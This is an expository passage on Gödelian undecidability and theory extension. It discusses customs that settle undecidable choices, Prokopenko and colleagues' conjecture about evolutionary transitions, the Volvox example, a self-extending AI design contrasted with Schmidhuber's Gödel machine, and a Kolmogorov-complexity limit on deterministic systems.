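A custom can also spread because it is useful, even if the belief behind it is false. Suppose people in the river town believe that crossing the bridge on Fridays brings bad luck, and the crew repairs the bridge on Fridays. The belief prevents accidents, so it may survive for generations. Other customs need no true belief. A family can agree to meet at the ferry landing if they get separated, but any other well-known place would work as well. Devereaux and Koppl's argument is more convincing for coordination than for finding truths.

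*Embracing undecidability* (2020) warns that scientists behave as if they could know the truth, which can cause severe cognitive mistakes. An agent that has chosen an answer by custom or chance can reduce this danger by acting on the answer but recording it as a guess to reconsider later.

### Building a successor theory

An agent can also add an answer to its theory as a new axiom. The new theory has its own open questions, so the agent can repeat the step. Some researchers think this process explains how life became more complex, or that it could make artificial intelligence open-ended.

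Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, apply the idea to evolution. They start from established mathematics, including Turing's oracle machines. An oracle machine is a computer with access to answers that no ordinary program can calculate, such as whether any given ordinary program stops. It still cannot calculate whether any given machine with the same oracle stops. That takes a stronger oracle, and machines with the stronger oracle have the same limit.

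Prokopenko and colleagues' main claim about biology is a conjecture. Organisms produce large-scale patterns by interacting with their environment, and they can encode these patterns in small components such as genes. But any particular code can represent only some of what is possible in the environment. Prokopenko and colleagues propose that this mismatch creates tensions, which evolution resolves through a major transition, such as the origin of multicellular life. The transition opens up new possibilities and creates new tensions. They offer this as a basis for the hypothesis that evolution has a direction, towards greater complexity.

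One reviewed case is *Volvox*, a green alga that lives in colonies. In many cells, the same structure can support either swimming or cell division, but not both at once, so single-celled organisms usually swim and reproduce at different times. In *Volvox*, some cells specialise in swimming and others in reproduction, so the colony can do both at once. This conflict led to a new form of organisation, but it is not an undecidable sentence, because a complete theory of a small set of cells could describe both the conflict and its solution. To connect such cases with Gödel's theorem, one would have to show that the organism faces a question its code can express but not settle.

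Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) propose an artificial intelligence design that uses undecidable questions to develop new theories (*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*). One level of the system reasons about the world, and a second level examines that reasoning. When a proof attempt stalls, the second level uses the unfinished attempt to build candidates for a successor theory. The old theory's valid reasoning must remain valid when translated into the successor, and the successor must settle at least one question that was undecidable in the old theory.

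Hegelich and colleagues contrast this with computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own program only after proving that the change is useful. Its starting axioms therefore limit how it can change. Hegelich and colleagues drop the proof requirement and accept that a successor may fail or introduce new contradictions.

However, their two conditions do not distinguish sound successors from unsound ones. If T is sound, an agent can add either T's Gödel sentence G or "not G". Both new theories are consistent, keep everything T proves and settle a question that T leaves open, but only the theory with G is sound. So an agent could keep replacing its theory with a larger one without getting closer to the truth.

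Hegelich and colleagues present their laws of intelligent systems as design interpretations and use Gödel's theorem as an engineering heuristic that need not hold strictly. They also report a mathematical result about Kolmogorov complexity: no system with a fixed description, fixed rules and a fixed starting point can generate a history that contains irreducible new information. Connecting finitely many such systems does not remove this limit.

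If the rules involve no chance, a program can reproduce the first n steps of the system's history from the system's description, its rules, its starting point and the number n. If the description, rules and starting point together take 10,000 bits, a million steps of history can be described in only slightly more, because the number one million takes about 20 bits. New information must therefore come from outside the system, for example from observing coin tosses.

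Despite this limit, a system can keep building new theories forever. A short, fixed program can add G, G₁, G₂ and so on, so the whole series contains very little information in Kolmogorov's sense.
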